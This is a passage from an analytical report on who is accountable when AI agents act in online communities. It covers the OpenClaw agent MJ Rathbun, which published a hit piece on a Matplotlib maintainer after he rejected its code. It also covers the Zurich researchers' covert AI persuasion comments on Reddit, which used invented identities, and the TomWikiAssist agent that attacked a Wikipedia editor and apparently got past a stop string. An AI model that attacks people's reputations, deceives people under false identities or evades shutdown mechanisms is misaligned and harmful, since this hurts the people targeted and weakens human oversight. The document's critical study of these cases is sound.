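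That is difficult even for the largest companies. Greig (2026), in *Congressional probe faults Match Group*, reports a congressional finding that in the first nine months of 2025, nearly 1.5 million scammers and other bad actors matched with legitimate users on Tinder and Hinge, which are meant only for humans. The figure covers many kinds of abuse, so it doesn't show how many profiles used stolen photos.

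### Dating companies shut out other people's agents

Match Group, which owns Tinder and Hinge, became stricter about AI during 2026. When The Next Web reported that people were asking ChatGPT and Claude to write their dating messages, the apps were not screening for it, and Match's chief executive, Spencer Rascoff, said "there's not much we can do." In November he wrote in The New York Times that the company did not want AI agents taking over the functions of its apps, even on behalf of real people. Match had set up barriers to stop agents from reviewing profiles and sending messages, according to Infobae's *Tinder y Hinge prohibieron que asistentes de IA elijan perfiles* (2026).

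Rascoff argues that some of the effort of dating may be necessary. He thinks people have little chance of connecting authentically and eventually meeting if agents write their messages. His rule would have kept Luo's agent from joining if Match had detected it. Infobae could not establish how Match detects agents or whether it punishes people who use them.

Match's rule bans agents that users bring from elsewhere, but dating apps still offer their own AI features. Hinge suggests ways to start a conversation. Grindr, a competitor, sells a service called Edge for $120 a month that assesses compatibility and recommends dates, according to Marketplace's *Dating apps are refocusing in hopes of regaining users* (2026).

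There is a good case for the ban, because it keeps all the AI on a site under one operator, as on LinkedIn. Match also has a commercial reason to prefer the ban, because it protects its own AI features from competition.

Demand for AI help with dating is unlikely to go away. Match surveyed about 1,000 American singles aged 18 to 39, and roughly 64% said AI helps them with profiles and conversations, according to Axios' *Match Group says singles want AI help* (2026). Some of them may use outside agents whatever the rules are. If a site's only response is to exclude those agents, users will have a strong reason to hide them, and the site will know less about how many are in use.

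### Who set the goals, and who answered

Sage set the Village's goal, and the agents chose to pursue it by email. Luo's instruction was so loose that his agent chose the purpose as well as the method. Nobody has publicly identified the person behind "June Wu". David Krueger of the University of Montreal told AFP that liability in such cases may depend on whether the agent was badly designed or the user told it to misbehave. Luo's profile seems to have resulted from both a vague instruction and an agent that did not check.

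Sage and anyone who visited the website could watch its agents work. But the agents produce so much that Sage can bring only a fraction of it to light, according to Binksmith. Luo found out what his agent was doing after it had started. Nectar AI was in the best position to see all the agents on its own site, but would not have seen what they did elsewhere.

Luo's broad instruction was the only consent anyone affected had given to what happened. The ability to stop it varied widely. Sage could halt the emails and did so on the fifth day. Luo could shut down his agent, but Chong depended on Nectar AI to remove the profile and on X to remove any fake account. A model provider can sometimes cut off an agent that causes harm, but Clark expects that option to disappear for agents like these once freely downloadable models are good enough to run them.

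Sage quickly accounted for its actions. Willison published his reconstruction the day after Pike received the email, and Binksmith replied with an explanation and admitted that the rule should have come sooner. Willison had no power over Sage, yet the exchange had most of what Bovens asks for, because someone asked questions and judged the answers, and Sage's reputation was at stake. The published transcripts made this possible by letting Willison work out what had happened without Sage's help.

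AFP asked MoltMatch, Nectar AI and X similar questions about the site and had received no response when it published. Chong had no transcript to search and could not name an operator. Some laws exempt private users even when someone can identify them.

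## An agent's public attack on a software maintainer

An unidentified operator was also behind an attack on a programmer's reputation in February 2026. An OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun had offered code to Matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code. The agent then published an article of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice. The agent's operator came forward days later but stayed anonymous.

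Shambaugh, the victim, is also the main source. He told the story in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of four posts on The Shamblog. Outsiders can check some of it, because the agent submitted its code and commented in public, and Shambaugh released data on its activity on GitHub. The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026) gives the same order of events. But the only evidence for what happened on the operator's machine is the operator's account.

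### The refusal, the article and the apology

People download Matplotlib about 130 million times a month. Its maintainers had been receiving a surge of poor contributions written with AI, so they required that any new code involve a person who understood the changes. Larson (2026), in *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers*, points out that the project publishes a clear policy on AI, which the agent's request did not follow.

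The maintainers had also set this task aside for beginners. Shambaugh wrote in his second post on The Shamblog that he had spent more time describing the problem and measuring the possible speedup than it would have taken to fix it himself, because he wanted a newcomer to learn from it. The maintainers later decided that the speedup was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they wouldn't have accepted the code from anyone.

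Shambaugh closed the request on 10 February. The agent replied with a link to its article and the words "Judge the code, not the coder." It had searched his past contributions and looked for personal information about him online. The article portrayed him as insecure and afraid of competition, and he said it also presented invented details as fact. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* dates the attack to 11 February.

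Shambaugh answered on GitHub that such an attack would normally lead to an immediate ban, but that he would hold off because the situation was so new. He added that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for its conduct in the community. On Wednesday an apology appeared in the agent's name for having "crossed a line" and broken the project's code of conduct. The Register could not tell whether the agent or its operator had written it.

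Shambaugh later charted the agent's GitHub activity using a method Robert Lehmann sent him. According to his third post on The Shamblog, the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the article eight hours after it started.

Accounts differ on how long the article stayed up. The Register found that it had been removed from the blog, though its text remained in GitHub's record of changes. Shambaugh later wrote that the article was still up after the apology. He informally estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog.

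Ars Technica, a news site, then made things worse by publishing quotes from Shambaugh that he had never written. It retracted the story and admitted that an AI tool had generated the quotes, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh sees this as accountability working properly, because readers knew whom to blame and the site had a reputation to protect. Nobody could put the same pressure on MJ Rathbun's operator.

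### "You respond, dont ask me"

In a statement quoted in Shambaugh's fourth post on The Shamblog, the operator described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but not the strangers it dealt with. It set its own reminders to look for projects, write code and answer comments.

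The operator also told the agent to blog often, so that they could read about its work instead of getting messages. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

The operator denied ordering the article or reading it before publication. The denial includes the clause "I did tell it what to say", which is apparently missing a "not". When the agent passed on complaints about the article, the operator told it only to "act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the operator did not explain why. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology to Shambaugh: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

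The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, the text file in which OpenClaw stores an agent's personality. It described MJ Rathbun as a "scientific programming God" and encouraged strong opinions, blunt criticism, swearing and support for free speech. It also instructed the agent not to stand down when it was right. The only firm limits were bans on being "an asshole" and on leaking private information. Like OpenClaw's default version, the file invited the agent to edit it.

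Shambaugh was struck mainly by how ordinary the file was. Getting a model to behave badly usually takes elaborate tricks called jailbreaks, and this file contained none. Its rule against unpleasantness was vague, and the lines about bluntness and persistence conflicted with it. A rule telling the agent to ask before publishing anything about a named person would have been much clearer, and the operator could have written it without foreseeing this article.

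### Three explanations and their odds

Shambaugh considered three ways the article could have come about and gave odds for each.

| Explanation | Odds | Evidence he gives |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published it without direction or approval | 75% | Continuous activity for 59 hours; research and long posts produced too fast for a person; text that reads like AI writing, unlike the operator's; an apology and no further attacks |
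| The operator ordered or approved it | 20% | An anonymous operator whose statement nobody can verify; the ability to message the agent throughout; six days of silence; possible motives such as attention or trolling |
| A person posed as an AI agent | 5% | No earlier attack of this kind; an estimate from Tsinghua University that people posing as bots produced 54% of activity on Moltbook |

The first explanation covers two possibilities. The operator may have written a combative file and then paid little attention, which would fit the lines that have spelling mistakes and sound distinctly human. Or the agent may have made the file more combative by editing it. Other lines read like AI text, the operator did not know when the lines about standing firm and free speech had appeared, and the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. Shambaugh thinks the truth is probably somewhere between the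 two.

The 59 hours of continuous activity are strong evidence against a person posing as an agent, since a person would have had to sleep. They are much weaker evidence about whether the operator ordered the attack, because an agent can run for 59 hours and still receive one instruction in the eighth hour. The operator and the agent posted matching versions of the instruction file, but this doesn't help much either, because the operator could have arranged both posts.

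The gap between 75% and 20% therefore rests largely on weaker evidence, such as the apology and the operator's coming forward. Shambaugh's odds are a reasonable guess but could easily be wrong. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a short comment with the same title as Shambaugh's series, Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well publish such an attack on its own. He also noted that an operator could easily prompt one to do it.

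Complete logs might have settled the matter, but the operator deleted the virtual machine, according to the agent's GitHub profile. Shambaugh had asked the operator to shut the agent down, and he asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record.

### Why the answer matters less to the victim

Shambaugh argues that people worry too much about whether the operator ordered the attack. If the operator did, one person with a hundred agents could harass thousands of people. If nobody did, software attacked someone who had got in its way. Either way, the victim faces a persuasive attack that an unknown party can carry out with little effort. He adds that if an agent can drift into this behaviour by accident, someone could easily steer one into it on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute disclosed in its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, that an agent under test had used false identities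 to pressure a real maintainer.

He is right about the victim's position, but the explanation matters for prevention. Requiring an operator's approval before an agent publishes would stop an accident caused by neglect, but a malicious operator would approve the article. The explanation also matters in court, because some legal claims depend on what the operator knew.

### What each party could have known and done

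The operator knew the most and had the most control. They could have read the blog, changed the instruction file, required approval for posts or shut down the machine. An operator who gives an agent a combative personality, tells it to publish often and discourages it from asking questions should expect it to publish a hostile post about somebody sooner or later. Under Thompson's standard, that is enough to make the operator responsible. Once the complaints arrived, the operator no longer had to foresee the problem to be responsible for it.

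The model providers are harder to judge. The operator switched between several models from different companies, so no company could see everything the agent did. The Decoder presents this as the reason for the switching, while Shambaugh's wording leaves open whether it was intended.

Suppose an agent uses one company's model to fix bugs on Monday, a second company's to argue with maintainers on Tuesday and a third company's to write blog posts on Wednesday. The first company sees ordinary bug fixes, and the third sees requests for strongly worded articles. Neither can tell that the same agent had its code rejected and then turned to personal attacks.

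But switching models hides a single act less well than it hides such a pattern. A language model needs details about a person to write a detailed article about them, so the company whose model wrote this one probably had Shambaugh's name, at least some of the research on him and the finished text. Its model could have refused. Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude do refuse such requests when people make them through the companies' websites. But if one model refuses, the operator can try another, and the second company won't know about the first refusal.

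The split also makes it harder to hold anyone accountable afterwards. The AI Incident Database lists the underlying model as unknown, so there is no particular provider to question. Several companies may hold some of the records needed to judge each contributor individually, but probably only the operator's machine held all of them.

According to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), OpenClaw stores all its data on the user's own machine, with no central server between user and agent. Its developers therefore had no routine way to watch MJ Rathbun or switch it off.

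They did choose the defaults, which encouraged agents to have opinions, to try to work things out before asking, and to revise their own personality files. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), an October paper on an AI model, reproduces an OpenClaw prompt that puts human oversight first and has the agent pause and ask when instructions conflict. It isn't known whether MJ Rathbun had similar instructions in February. Such a default is worth having, but operators can remove it because the software is open source.

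Aside from the operator, GitHub was in the best position to act. It hosted the agent's account and, judging by the web address, its blog, so it could have suspended the account and taken down the blog. A GitHub spokesperson told The Register that people may set up a "machine account" with a valid email address if they accept responsibility for what it does. According to The Register, GitHub did not specify whether they must also provide a working public address or answer inquiries.

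The Register emailed the agent's Gmail address but had received no reply by the time it published. GitHub's terms therefore made someone responsible but gave Shambaugh no way to reach them. An agent identifier, a label that links an agent to whoever is responsible for it, could help if someone has verified the link.

Matplotlib's maintainers could refuse the code and ban the account, but they had no power over the blog. Their policy kept unreviewed code out of the library, but enforcing it exposed the volunteer who closed the request to the attack. Projects could close such requests from a shared account, which would make it harder to single out one person.

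### Defamation by an article nobody read

A victim who wants compensation must first find out whom to sue. American courts let people sue an unnamed "John Doe" and seek orders requiring companies to hand over account records, usually after showing that the claim has some merit. GitHub's email records or a model provider's payment records might have identified MJ Rathbun's operator. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt. He mentions no lawsuit in his account of the aftermath, so the legal arguments remain untested on these facts.

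Shambaugh's most obvious legal claim is defamation, which in American law generally requires a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation and reaches at least one other person. A court might treat the speculation about his motives as opinion, so the invented details would probably give him a better case.

He would also have to prove fault. A private person must usually show at least negligence, while a public figure must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. This stricter test favours an operator who never reads what the agent publishes, because it is hard to know that an unread statement is false. Whether a volunteer maintainer counts as a public figure in a dispute about his project could therefore decide the case.

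To get around this difficulty, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that the people who design, deploy and use AI programs be judged by objective standards such as reasonable care. Their reason is that the programs themselves have no intentions. The stricter test exists so that fear of lawsuits doesn't keep people out of public debate, and software has no such fear. Ayres and Balkin compare a defamatory program to a defective product rather than to a careless journalist.

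Under their approach, a court could ask whether it was reasonable to run this agent with this instruction file, a public blog and no review. That seems a better question than whether the operator knew about a sentence they had not read. The proposal is less convincing for people who publish their own views with an agent's help, because they can still be scared away from public debate.

Earlier complaints concerned the companies behind chatbots. According to The Register, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in 2023 over false claims ChatGPT had made about him, and lost. OpenAI argued in part that it had warned users about inaccurate output. That defence would be weaker for MJ Rathbun's article, because people who found it on the open web may not have seen any such warning.

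### Negligence and the law of agency

A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and damage caused by the breach. The instruction file and the lack of supervision make the breach look fairly clear. The duty and the damage are harder to establish, because courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for harm to reputation or income alone.

The six days after publication might support another argument for liability. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, says that people can be liable if they intentionally and unreasonably leave defamatory material on property they control. That rule suits a wall or a noticeboard, and a court might not extend it to a blog. Shambaugh would also have to resolve the conflicting accounts of when the article came down.

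In law, an agent has to be a person, and the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. An AI agent's operator is therefore not in the same legal position as an employer, who is usually liable for wrongs an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer never ordered them. This difference doesn't necessarily help the operator, who can't blame the program as a separate wrongdoer if it is only a tool.

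*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) uses agency law and economics mainly to explain why delegation goes wrong. An agent exercises discretion, may know things its principal doesn't, and may not be loyal. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well for AI agents, because their decisions are hard to interpret and they can act at great speed and scale.

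A comment from MJ Rathbun's account defended the agent with a similar argument. According to the comment, an employer can discipline or dismiss a subordinate, but an operator can do little to an agent beyond adding a note to its prompt. That is wrong, because an operator can switch an agent off, as Rathbun's operator eventually did. Monitoring the agent was not especially difficult either, since it was already writing a blog for its operator to read. It had also been told not to ask for guidance. Kolt's concern would apply better to someone trying to supervise a hundred such agents.

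### What European product liability leaves out

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. It expressly covers software, and an injured person can claim against the manufacturer of a defective product without proving negligence. Even so, it would do little for someone in Shambaugh's position:

- It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and some loss of data. Damage to reputation alone does not qualify.
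- It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may exclude OpenClaw. A company that sells access to a model could still be liable if the model was defective and caused a type of harm the directive covers.
- Its claims are against manufacturers and certain other businesses, so they would not normally reach a private person who merely runs an agent.
- It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, too late for an attack in February.

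The European Commission also proposed rules to make it easier to prove fault and causation in lawsuits over harm caused by AI, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw them. Victims of an attack like this one must therefore rely mostly on national defamation and negligence law.

Even a good legal claim may not be worth the cost to a volunteer who cannot show lost income. Shambaugh's fastest remedy was to publish his own account, which he spent hours drafting on the day of the attack. He thinks it worked, but he had unusual advantages. He already knew the attack's author was an AI agent, understood how OpenClaw worked and had removed his personal information from data brokers. He does not expect the next thousand targets to be as well prepared.

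## How Reddit and Wikipedia volunteers dealt with AI accounts

Scott Shambaugh's project had a rule against unreviewed AI code, but the project had no power over MJ Rathbun's blog. Volunteers on Reddit and Wikipedia have the same problem on a larger scale, but they have more ways to deal with it because their sites have detailed rules on automated accounts and people who can block them. On Reddit, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments for about four months, and the moderators found out only when the researchers told them. On Wikipedia, an AI agent admitted it was an AI when volunteers challenged it, and an administrator soon blocked it.

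### The Zurich experiment on r/changemyview

Reddit is divided into forums called subreddits, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators. On r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their mind, they award it a "delta", so researchers can easily count successful arguments. The forum had 3.8 million users when the experiment became public in April 2025, according to Ho (2025).

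University researchers ran an unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit's r/changemyview (CMV), whose rules forbid bots and undisclosed AI-generated text. The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025 and used dozens of accounts, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025). 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports more than a thousand comments, and The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports more than 1,700. Even the higher figure is only about fourteen a day, which would hardly stand out on such a large forum.

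The forum's moderators, the CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*, published the researchers' own description of the study and an extract from their draft paper. A personalised comment was produced like this:

1. A language model read the poster's history on Reddit and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
2. Another model used those guesses and the post itself to write a reply.
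3. A researcher checked that the reply was not harmful, and one of the accounts posted it without disclosing that an AI had written it.

A person checked every comment, so these accounts were not AI agents in the strict sense. Sage later adopted the same safeguard for the AI Village, but it did not prevent problems here. The reviewers approved a comment whose supposed author described being a victim of statutory rape at 15. Other accounts posed as a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. The reviewers belonged to the team that wanted the experiment to work, and they judged harm by their own standards.

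The invented identities also make this a network intervention. Someone arguing about sexual assault may give a survivor's opinion more weight than a stranger's, and the accounts used that credibility under false identities.

The draft's preliminary result was that AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, according to PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*, which relayed a report in *New Scientist*. The moderators doubted the design, partly because the researchers had used several models for different parts of the study. The figure may also be partly due to lying, since an account that can invent whatever life story suits the argument has an advantage over an honest person.

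### Whether the study needed secrecy

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule but defended the decision. They argued that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. They also thought the lack of field experiments on AI persuasion was an unacceptable gap in knowledge. Ethics committees sometimes waive consent on similar grounds, when the risk is small and asking people first would spoil the result.

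The moderators replied that OpenAI had recently tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't agreed. Their reply answers only part of the defence, because a test on old posts can show whether readers find an AI's argument convincing, but not whether the person who holds the opinion would give it up.

The moderators' better argument was that manipulating people is different from observing them. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the team is happy to help researchers, especially those who ask first, and pointed to a list of studies the forum had taken part in (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025).

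A reader who commented on that article proposed a compromise, based on the ethicist Sissela Bok's point that a society can agree to keep some war plans secret without learning what they are. Similarly, the researchers could have asked members whether they would accept deceptive posts at some point, for research that might help the forum. The reader suspected that most members would refuse, and the moderators say they would have refused too, but expecting a refusal is a poor reason not to ask.

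The researchers could have set up their own forum for people who had agreed to such experiments, but as the same reader pointed out, it would probably have attracted too few people. r/changemyview was useful to the researchers because its moderators and members had spent years making it a good place to argue, and the experiment used up some of that work without their permission.

Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The researchers' university thought the risks, such as trauma, were minimal. They may have been talking about different kinds of harm. The university's example was an injury to an individual, and quite possibly few posters suffered one. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University worried about the forum as a whole, because people who suspect they are arguing with bots may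 stop taking part in good faith.

Getting consent from each poster who received a reply can't fix that second harm, because other members read the same comments and anyone who joins later inherits the suspicion. Like Carla in the five-person network, they are affected by an exchange they took no part in. A committee that considers only the risks to each research subject will miss them, which is a good reason to require researchers to get the moderators' permission as well.

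### What the ethics review did

A University of Zurich ethics commission had approved the study. According to the CMV Mod Team, the approval covered arguments based on values, and the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting the commission again. The researchers had also mentioned a provision for group applications, which allows researchers to apply before fully defining each study in the group.

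Such flexibility is sensible for a series of similar questionnaires but poorly suited to a field experiment, where the risk depends heavily on the details. An AI that argues from somebody's stated values is fairly close to what members expect from a debate. One that first compiles a profile of the person from old posts is much more intrusive, yet the two studies could look nearly identical in an application written in general terms.

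The moderators filed a complaint with the university. They wanted it to apologize publicly, advise against publishing the study, review how the study was approved, and require researchers to get permission from moderators before experimenting on their members. The commission investigated and formally warned the principal investigator. It also promised stricter scrutiny, including coordination with communities before future experiments.

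The commission did not block the paper, replying that it had no legal authority to do so. The university added that suppressing the results would be disproportionate given their importance. The moderators wanted the paper to stay unpublished as a deterrent, since publication would reward the researchers for breaking the rule. By 30 April, the public link to the draft no longer worked, and Retraction Watch had replaced it with a copy it had downloaded.

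The complaint produced accountability in Bovens's sense, because a forum, the commission, questioned an identifiable person, judged the conduct and imposed a consequence. However, the commission had approved the study itself, so its own judgement was also in question. The people the accounts had deceived had no say in the outcome, and the moderators didn't tell them the researchers' names. The moderators respected a request for anonymity and said they would remove comments that speculated about the researchers' identities.

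The researchers told the moderators in March, but the moderators waited until late April to tell everyone else so that the university had time to respond. This was considerate towards the university, but it left people who had confided in a fictional survivor believing he was real for another month.

When the moderators announced the experiment, they handled the evidence well. They listed 13 accounts that were still active, locked the accounts' comments, and left them up so that members could read them in context. If the moderators had deleted everything immediately, members could not have found out whether an AI had replied to them.

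A moderator can ban an account from one forum, but only Reddit itself can remove it from the whole site or afford lawyers to pursue a university. The company had already removed some of the accounts for violating its terms, apparently without anyone connecting them to a single project, and it later suspended the 13 accounts on the list. Ho reported that Reddit called the study an "improper and highly unethical experiment", and 404 Media reported that it was issuing "formal legal demands" against the researchers.

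### How Wikipedia approves a bot

Reddit's volunteers had a rule against bots but little chance of finding one that hid. English Wikipedia has allowed useful bots since 2002, and its editors ask most of the important questions before a bot starts work. Wikipedia's bot policy sets out the process:

1. The operator opens a separate account for the bot, usually with "Bot" in its name, and identifies their own account prominently on the bot's page.
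2. The operator files a public request stating precisely what the bot will do, how often it will run and whether a person will assist it. The request should link to any discussions that show other editors want the task done.
3. Any editor can comment. Members of the Bot Approvals Group, whom the community chooses for their technical skill and experience, also ask questions.
4. The group typically allows a short trial. The operator checks the bot's edits and repairs any mistakes, and other editors can watch.
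5. The group approves or declines the task. A completely new task usually needs another request.
6. Editors can later ask for a re-examination, which can end with new conditions or the loss of approval. Administrators, who are experienced editors with extra powers, can block a bot that breaks its terms.

An editor quoted in the policy compares approval to a driving licence. People can get into trouble for driving without one, even if they drive well, and having one doesn't entitle them to run anybody over.

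This process identifies the operator by username, so Wikipedia doesn't need to know who the person is offline. It expects the operator to be an editor in good standing with experience of the kind of task the bot will perform. An operator in good standing has something to lose, which MJ Rathbun's operator did not. This works well for a community that values anonymity, but it helps less when someone wants compensation.

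The policy also includes a modest form of consent. Newsletter bots should preferably let people opt out, and editors can mark a page to keep cooperating bots away. The AI Village had no similar provisions when its agents sent thank-you emails.

But the process assumes that an operator can describe the task. If an agent is told to write about whatever it finds interesting, nobody can describe precisely what it will do or test all of it in a trial. Two other requirements fit AI agents just as badly. With rare exceptions, unsupervised bots may not make changes that depend on context, even spelling corrections. Operators also should not use the bot's account to answer messages about the bot, so that a person deals with complaints.

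### TomWikiAssist from first edit to block

TomWikiAssist broke all three expectations. Its operator, Bryan Jacobs, is the chief technology officer of Covexent, a financial technology company. He set up the agent with OpenClaw, as MJ Rathbun's operator had, and ran it on Anthropic's Claude. The fullest account is *TomWikiAssist*, an article on The Wikipedian, a blog about Wikipedia.

| Date in 2026 | Events |
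|---|---|
| Mid-February | Editors begin a discussion of how to protect Wikipedia from AI agents |
| First week of March | TomWikiAssist starts editing and creates several articles |
| 6 March and shortly after | Volunteers flag its writing as AI-generated. The agent admits what it is, and an administrator blocks it |
| Within a week of the block | The administrator asks what it was for. The agent answers a day later, and complains about another editor when he tries to stop it |
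| By 12 March | The agent loses access to its talk page, and its blog carries its version of events |
| 19 March | Editors report a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind |
| 20 March | Wikipedia adopts its rule against AI-written article text |

Wikipedia blocked TomWikiAssist about two weeks before the new rule, under the much older requirement that bots have approval. Wikipedia also already had a guideline against using AI to write new articles from scratch. Some press accounts reverse the order of the block and the new rule. *Izbacili chatbota iz Wikipedije, ovaj počeo prigovarati na blogu*, a Croatian report from tportal, presents TomWikiAssist as the first notable case after the rule.

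The rule of 20 March went further and prohibited editors from using AI to generate or rewrite any article content. It has two exceptions, which let editors use AI to copyedit their own text and to help translate articles from other Wikipedias, according to *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026) in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper. Editors agreed on the rule in a request for comment, a public discussion that continues until they reach a consensus.

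The agent wrote articles about artificial intelligence and long-term forecasting, including ones on Long Bets, Constitutional AI and Scalable Oversight. The Wikipedian judged the Long Bets article good enough to pass a casual reading but not an expert one. Volunteer patrollers, who review every new article, recognised the style. According to ForkLog, an editor named SecretSpectre first noticed the account and another, Chaotic Enby, blocked it. Chaotic Enby also proposed the March rule.

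TomWikiAssist disclosed that it was an AI only after someone asked. It then stated on its user page that an AI agent operated the account and took responsibility for checking its sources. This claim of responsibility was of no use to anyone, because an agent cannot lose a reputation or face consequences for a mistake.

The agent's complaint that it had edited accurately "for weeks" before being flagged is hard to reconcile with other reports. The Wikipedian and IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) both date its first edits to the first week of March, so it had been editing for only days when it was flagged.

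### The stop string

One editor tried to stop the agent without waiting for an administrator. He used its talk page to post a string of characters that triggers safety features in systems built on Claude. The string should have stopped the agent when it read the page.

Accounts disagree on whether this worked. According to The Wikipedian, the agent fell silent after the first attempt but not after the second, about a week later. The editor then searched GitHub and found evidence that the operator had changed the agent's code in between. In *The Interrogation*, TomWikiAssist (2026) claims that the string has no effect on its responses. The Wikipedian's version explains more, but the agent could have gone quiet the first time for another reason.

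An off switch that any affected person can press is appealing because it doesn't depend on finding the operator, but this one was less reliable than an ordinary block on the account. It works only on one company's models, and an operator can filter the string out, as Jacobs may have done. It also relies on planting text in a page that an agent will read. Criminals use the same method to hijack agents, so a careful operator has good reason to block it, even if they would obey an honest request to stop.

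### The agent's complaints and Jacobs's part

Blocked accounts can usually still write on their own talk page to appeal. TomWikiAssist used its page to claim that the editor who had posted the string had committed misconduct. It cited Wikipedia's rules on civility and harassment, objected to the word "clanker", a slur for robots, and argued that asking who ran it was an attack on a private person. It couldn't file a formal complaint while blocked, so it asked an uninvolved editor to file one.

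Like MJ Rathbun's article, this was an attempt to damage a volunteer's standing. It failed because the editors who read it already knew what had happened and an administrator could close the page. The agent then published its story on a blog and on Moltbook, where Wikipedia's administrators had no authority.

The blog post called the block "fair" but objected to the questions that followed. Chaotic Enby had asked whether Jacobs told the agent to edit Wikipedia or the agent decided to do so itself. According to TomWikiAssist, Jacobs set a general direction, the agent chose the articles, and Jacobs did not review the edits before they went live.

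Jacobs thought that important subjects were missing from Wikipedia and that the agent could do "a decent job" of adding them, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026). He called the ban an overreaction. He also said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience, so readers alarmed by an AI complaining about its treatment may have been reading a post that a person had requested. This makes the blog much weaker evidence of what an agent does when left alone.

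Jacobs told the journalist Bill Adair in an interview that he had simply instructed the agent to write what it found interesting. Al Jazeera's *روبوت يحرر الموسوعة.. صدمة ويكيبيديا تكشف مستقبل المعرفة*, an Arabic report on the interview, adds that he accepted full responsibility for any mistake the agent made. Some editors' alarm surprised him, and he partly regretted distressing them, but he did not regret the idea itself.

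That is a far better answer than Shambaugh got from MJ Rathbun's operator. But Jacobs gave it to journalists, while the agent answered the editors. Under the bot policy, Jacobs should have answered the editors.

The agent had also named Jacobs on its talk page without being asked. Wikipedia strictly forbids editors from revealing each other's identities, but nobody had foreseen that an account might reveal its own operator's identity. The editors could not tell whether the name was right. If an agent invents a name, or its operator gives it a false one, the community could blame a stranger. The editors were wise to block the account without waiting to find out who was behind it.

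### Five answers for each case

| Question | Zurich experiment | TomWikiAssist |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | The researchers, who wanted to measure persuasion | Jacobs, very loosely. The agent chose the subjects |
| Who could see its actions? | Anyone could read the comments, but only the researchers knew which were theirs | Anyone could read its edits. Jacobs did not review them in advance |
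| Did the affected people agree? | No, and the forum's rules forbade it | No, because Jacobs had not applied for approval |
| Who could stop it? | The researchers at any time. Moderators and Reddit could act against accounts they had identified | Jacobs at any time, or any Wikipedia administrator |
| Who answered afterwards? | The principal investigator, to the university | The agent, to editors, and Jacobs, to journalists |

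Both sites keep their discussions public, but this helped volunteers much more on Wikipedia. A Wikipedia article has to cite sources that anyone can look up, and somebody reviews it when it is new. A Reddit comment only has to convince the person reading it, who has no easy way to check whether an anonymous stranger really is a trauma counsellor. The same agent might therefore last days on Wikipedia and months on Reddit.

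### What volunteers do well

People who use a site regularly know what normal activity looks like there. Wikipedia's editors founded WikiProject AI Cleanup in 2023, and its guide to the signs of AI writing is based on articles that volunteers cleaned up. An outside regulator would take a long time to learn this and would probably not be interested in minor articles, such as one about Long Bets.

Volunteers can also act without settling who or what is responsible. Some editors wondered whether TomWikiAssist was a person playing a joke, and one replied that this made no difference to how they should proceed. The bot policy treats disruptive mass editing the same way, requiring an editor who makes errors at high speed to stop, whether a program or a person is making them. Shambaugh's three explanations for the attack on him would hardly matter to a Wikipedia administrator deciding whether to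 block the account.

Wikipedia also keeps a public history of every edit, so editors can reverse changes and outsiders can check whether blocking an account was reasonable. Reddit's moderators tried to provide a similar record by leaving the AI comments up.

All of this depends on someone doing the checking. Diff's *Notes from the Wiki AI Pre-Conference* (2026) describes a tool called AIlog, which flags edits whose summaries seem AI-written, on the assumption that the edits probably are too. Its presenter reported that a new editor attempts AI-written edits on English Wikipedia about every thirty minutes, or about 48 editors a day. About 55% of the tool's flags are false alarms, so if it caught all 48 editors, volunteers would have to check about 107 flags to find them. At five minutes per flag, that would take nearly nine hours a day, not including the time needed to repair articles.

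The presenter thought this error rate was good enough for sorting cases, and he is probably right as long as a person makes the decision. He was less sure that enough editors have the time and energy to follow up. Jacobs needed only one short instruction to create work for several people.

### Agents that do not admit what they are

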